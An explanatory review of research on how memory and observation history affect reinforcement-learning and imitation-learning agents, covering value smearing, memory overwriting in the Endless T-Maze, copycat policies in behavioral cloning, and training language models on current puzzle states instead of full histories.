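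The researchers trained agents with seven kinds of memory and one agent with none. Six of the memories were recurrent networks, which update a fixed-size list of numbers at every step: GRU, MinGRU, LRU, Gated DeltaNet (GDN), a linear transformer and a "test-time training" network. The seventh was an ordinary transformer, the architecture behind most language models, which stores past inputs and reads from them. Every network had a connection that bypassed the memory, so the policy could use the current image alone.

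The next table shows how memory affected the average return (the total reward in an episode, where 1 is a perfect game). Each number is the return with memory minus the return without it, calculated for the easiest version of each game over five training runs. The LRU had the best overall return of the seven.

| Game | LRU, state visible | LRU, state partly hidden | Transformer, state visible | Transformer, state partly hidden |
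|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator | +0.03 | +0.64 | −0.07 | +0.32 |
| Breakout | −0.09 | +0.50 | −1.44 | −0.66 |
| BattleShip | −0.01 | +0.47 | −0.50 | −0.07 |
| CountRecall | +0.07 | +0.21 | −0.08 | −0.05 |
| MineSweeper | +0.02 | +0.20 | −0.11 | −0.02 |
| NoisyPole | +0.05 | +0.17 | +0.04 | +0.15 |
| CartPole | 0.00 | +0.13 | 0.00 | +0.11 |
| Skittles | −0.01 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.14 |
| AutoEncode | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
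| Tetris | −0.76 | −0.76 | −0.76 | −0.76 |

The LRU's results fit the rule closely. Memory changed its return by less than 0.1 in nine of the ten games when the state was visible, and raised it by at least 0.11 in eight when part of the state was hidden. The transformer also benefited more from memory in most games when part of the state was hidden, but it usually did worse than the agent without memory. One reason is that this transformer, unlike the recurrent networks, couldn't carry its memory from one round of training to the next. In Tetris, all the agents with memory lost almost immediately, while the agent without memory did somewhat better in both versions, so adding memory can hurt performance whether or not the task requires it.

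Wang and colleagues separate this cost from the difficulty of remembering with two measures. The *Memory Bias* is the return with memory minus the return without it, both in the fully observable version. The *Observability Gap* is the return with memory in the fully observable version minus the return with memory in the partially observable one. The three returns are connected by simple arithmetic:

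return with memory, state hidden = return without memory, state visible + Memory Bias − Observability Gap

Two networks can therefore get nearly the same score for different reasons. Across all games and difficulty levels, GDN averaged a return of 0.469 and MinGRU 0.471 when the state was partly hidden. GDN's gap was smaller by 0.090, which suggests it reconstructed the state better, but its bias was worse by 0.091. Comparing only the returns would miss these differences.

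The average bias was negative for all seven architectures. Adding layers to the memory tended to make the bias worse, probably because deeper networks are harder to train. Making the recurrent state larger tended to shrink the gap. A builder can use the two measures to decide which change to try.

Adding memory doesn't always worsen an agent's overall performance in fully observable games. It improved the scores of R2D2, a recurrent agent from 2019, even on Atari games, where the screen shows most of the state. One possible reason for such gains, which Wang and colleagues mention, is that a memory module adds parameters, and these can let the network represent a better policy even if it remembers nothing useful. A better score after adding memory therefore doesn't establish that the agent needed to remember anything.

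### Credit for irrelevant history

To find out which images the trained agents used, Wang and colleagues examined the agents' value estimates, which predict future reward. For the last decision in an episode, they calculated how much a small change to each earlier image would alter the estimate. In a fully observable game, only the current image should affect the estimate.

In every such game, however, the first two thirds of the episode substantially influenced the final estimate. The researchers call this "value smearing". It occurred with two other learning algorithms and with all the memory architectures, even though each network could have bypassed its memory. It also occurred in an agent trained to predict only the next reward, so the difficulty of predicting the distant future isn't the only cause.

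A likely explanation is that old and new images contain overlapping information. A BattleShip board from ten moves ago shows most of the same hits and misses as the current one. A network can make good predictions from a mixture of the two, so training does little to make it use only the current board. The mixture works as long as new episodes resemble the training episodes.

Wang and colleagues took recorded episodes, added noise to a single past image, and recalculated the agent's later decisions. An agent without memory would go back to its usual actions at the next clean image. In the agents with memory, one noisy image could change the chosen action many steps later. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, this still happened after 50 and 100 steps.

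The noise might have affected the part of the network that processes images, so they also shuffled the first few images of an episode without altering the images themselves. This too changed later decisions, both for an LRU agent in BattleShip and MineSweeper and for a transformer agent in CartPole.

These tests show that irrelevant history can affect decisions, but they don't prove that value smearing causes the lower returns. Wang and colleagues leave that question open, and they didn't test language models. Some prompted models have a similar weakness, in that mistakes in their history lead to further mistakes, but the cause may be different.

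### Information that has to be overwritten

Tests of memory often reward an agent for storing one fact and keeping it until the end. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether trained agents can replace an old fact with a new one. Its main task, Endless T-Maze, is a chain of corridors in which the agent sees a cue at the start of each corridor for which way to turn at the far end. Each new corridor has a new cue, which makes the old one useless. The latest cue, a single bit, is therefore a sufficient summary of the past.

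They compared an agent without memory with four kinds of memory:

- **LSTM**, a recurrent network with a "forget gate". At each step, the gate uses the current input to decide how much of each stored number to keep.
- **FFM**, which lets stored information fade over time according to a set pattern.
- **SHM**, which stores information in a matrix and adjusts how strongly to keep each part, but has no explicit step for forgetting.
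- **GTrXL**, a transformer that keeps a cache of its past internal states.

The corridors either all had the same length or had random lengths up to a maximum. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent took every turn correctly.

| Maximum length | Lengths | Corridors | LSTM | FFM | SHM | GTrXL | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Fixed | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
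| 5 | Fixed | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| 10 | Fixed | 10 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 5 | Random | 1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| 5 | Random | 3 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 10 | Random | 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

With one corridor, the agent only has to remember the cue, and the LSTM, FFM and SHM all did this perfectly when the corridor length was fixed at five. With several corridors of random length, only the LSTM succeeded reliably. FFM's results fit its design, in which memory fades at a set rate. This can work when new cues arrive on a regular schedule, but not when the timing varies.

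Shchendrigin and colleagues rank the agents in the order LSTM, FFM, GTrXL, SHM, and no memory. The order of GTrXL and SHM is uncertain. In the conference version of the paper, they ranked SHM ahead of GTrXL based on the same results.

Cherepanov and colleagues distinguish short-term memory, where the needed event is still within the agent's context, from long-term memory, where it isn't. GTrXL needed only short-term memory, because its context was longer than the episode and so always included the cue. Yet with a single corridor, it did no better than guessing. The researchers suspect that it had trouble learning from rare rewards.

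To check whether gates explain the LSTM's success, it was compared with a plain recurrent network, which has no gates, and a GRU, which has two gates instead of three. The plain network handled only a few changes to the number of corridors. The GRU handled more of them and some changes in length, and the LSTM did best. This supports the idea that learned forgetting helps, but the LSTM and the GRU differ in more than how they forget.

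The evidence is also weaker than the paper implies. The paper describes its results as averages of ten training runs with standard errors, and it reports a success rate of 0.69 ± 0.31 for the LSTM with five fixed corridors of length ten. But ten success rates that average 0.69 can't have a standard error above 0.16, so this figure must come from three runs at most. The LSTM's lead with random corridor lengths is still too large and consistent to doubt, but the smaller differences could be due to chance.

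No agent showed that it could overwrite its memory selectively. In Color-Cubes, the agent has to find a cube of a certain color on a five-by-five grid with three cubes, some of which jump to new positions as it moves. After each success, it gets a new target, so facts about the other cubes matter too. All five agents scored zero, but we can't tell from this whether they failed to update their memories or never learned the task at all. Even with a single cube and nothing to overwrite, the LSTM agent solved only 52% of episodes, while the agents with the other three memories solved all of them.

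### Copying the previous action

An agent can also learn by imitating recorded demonstrations instead of earning rewards. History then creates another problem, which *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) illustrates with a car that can only brake or accelerate.

Suppose a demonstrator brakes at a red light for 50 steps and then accelerates for 50. A policy that repeats the previous action predicts every later action correctly except the first acceleration. On the road, the same policy would never stop braking. A policy that identifies the light's color from the current image and is wrong 5% of the time would match the demonstrations less well, but it would get the car moving.

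The paper proposes that this happens when the demonstrator's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can easily recover past actions from its input. Deleting the list of past actions may therefore not help, since the policy can still infer from two consecutive images whether the car was moving.

The problem is common. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) lists six earlier papers in which policies that saw past observations did worse than policies that saw only the current one. In one of those papers, de Haan and colleagues (2019) called the problem "causal confusion". Even when history improves a policy overall, the policy may still copy too often and perform worse than it could.

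Ordinary checks during training don't catch the mistake. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) explains that the policy's error is low on both the training demonstrations and the held-out ones, because both contain the same long runs of repeated actions. Finding the mistake requires letting the policy drive. In the paper's example, an expert brakes on seeing a pedestrian, while the copying policy brakes late or not at all. Reinforcement learning offers more protection, because the agent experiences the results of its own actions and a car that never starts moving earns no reward.

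The remedies all make past actions less useful as a shortcut. *Fighting Copycat Agents* uses adversarial training to make the policy disregard the previous action. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025), which studies planners for self-driving cars, describes two others. One hides the car's past positions in half of the training examples, so the policy has to learn from the rest of the scene. Because the history is hidden only part of the time, the policy can still use it when the current image isn't enough. The other adds a penalty for relying on past actions that leak into the input.

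Fine-tuning a language model on expert transcripts is also imitation learning. If the experts often open ten files in a row and the prompt lists past actions, both conditions for learning to copy past actions hold. The driving papers don't show how often language models learn to do this, but a builder can check by running the trained agent in its environment and counting repeated actions.

### Training language models on the current state

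Yuan and Xie tested the effect of history in reinforcement learning for language models. They used three puzzles whose current board is the whole state: Sudoku, Sokoban and Futoshiki, in which the player fills a grid with numbers that satisfy "greater than" and "less than" signs. For each puzzle, they trained separate versions of two small models with one of three kinds of prompt:

- **Moves only:** the starting board and the list of moves so far
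- **Current board:** the board as it is now, with no history
- **Full history:** every earlier board and move, plus the current board

Each model was first trained on a few thousand worked examples, then with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 otherwise. Yuan and Xie generated 128 solutions to each of 100 new puzzles. The table gives the percentage of correct solutions.

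| Model and prompt | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, moves only | 93.5 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, full history | 91.1 | 57.4 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, current board | 97.1 | 76.1 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, moves only | 0.0 | 1.0 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, full history | 83.0 | 43.6 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, current board | 86.0 | 89.7 | 79.8 |

The largest gains came from including the current board. With moves only, the model has to work out the board itself, and in four of the six cases it almost never solved the puzzle. The comparison between the current board and the full history is a better test of the rule, because the full history adds only redundant text. Deleting that text raised success in all six cases, by 3 to 46 percentage points. On puzzles harder than those in training, it raised success in five of six cases. The results have no error bars, and another training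 run might give different results, especially where the gap is small.

One experiment suggests that the models with full history had come to depend on it. When Yuan and Xie removed the current board from Qwen3-4B's prompt, its success fell to nearly zero in all three puzzles. When they removed the history but kept the board, success fell from 89.1% to 39.2% in Sudoku and from 58.2% to 3.1% in Sokoban. They conclude that the model relies primarily on the current board. But the board contains everything the model needs, so the large drops also mean that it had not learned to play without the history.

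More training on worked examples can fix this. In Sudoku, the researchers varied how much of this training Qwen2.5-3B completed before reinforcement learning. When it completed 43%, the model given the full history learned more slowly than the model given the current board and ended with a slightly lower score. When it completed all of the training, the two did equally well. With worked examples alone, the current board gave better results in four of six cases and the full history in two. Redundant history therefore seems to do the most harm when an agent starts out weak and must discover good moves by trial and error.

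### How much experience the agent needs

Yuan and Xie also give a theoretical argument for why states make trial and error cheaper. For an episode of H moves with a reward between 0 and 1 per move, they prove that the best policy found in training falls short of the optimal one by at most

H ε_opt + H C ε_stat + 2H³ ε_P

Here ε_opt is the error from imperfect optimisation, and ε_stat is the error in the agent's estimates of how good each move is. The factor C is large if the agent rarely visits the situations that the optimal policy visits, because its estimates there will be poor. The last term applies only when another model predicts the state, and ε_P is the chance per move that this prediction is wrong.

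The value of C depends on what counts as a situation. Suppose a Sudoku agent earns a point each time it correctly fills the topmost blank. So far, it picks blanks at random but always enters the right digit. With six blanks, it follows the optimal sequence in one of every 720 episodes on average. If each list of moves is a separate situation, C is √720, or about 27. If each combination of board and move is a situation, C is at most √60, or about 8, because different sequences lead to the same board. With twelve blanks, the corresponding values are about 22,000 and 74.

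These upper limits on the loss show that learning from states can come with a much better guarantee, but they don't show that learning from histories must always be slow. The last term limits the loss from errors in the predicted state. With twelve moves and one wrong prediction per thousand, it is about 3.5 points out of a possible 12. With one wrong prediction per hundred, it is about 35, so the bound guarantees nothing.

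The method therefore assumes that the true state, or a very good estimate of it, is available. During reinforcement learning, the puzzle program supplied the true board after each move. For the final tests, the researchers replaced the program with another language model that they had trained to predict the next board. This is feasible in a puzzle because each move changes the board by simple, known rules. When an agent searches a house for a mug, neither the program nor a prediction model can supply the contents of a closed drawer.

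The models also had to output each move without reasoning first. When Yuan and Xie allowed reasoning, the model tended to work out future boards and solve the puzzle as a whole. Supplying the board may therefore help less for models that reason at length.

Yuan and Xie suggest applying the method to programming and mathematical proofs, but they didn't test either. The state would be the current code and test results in programming, and the results established so far in a proof. They also point out that a shorter prompt is not automatically a state. For example, the current code may not record an instruction the user gave at the start.
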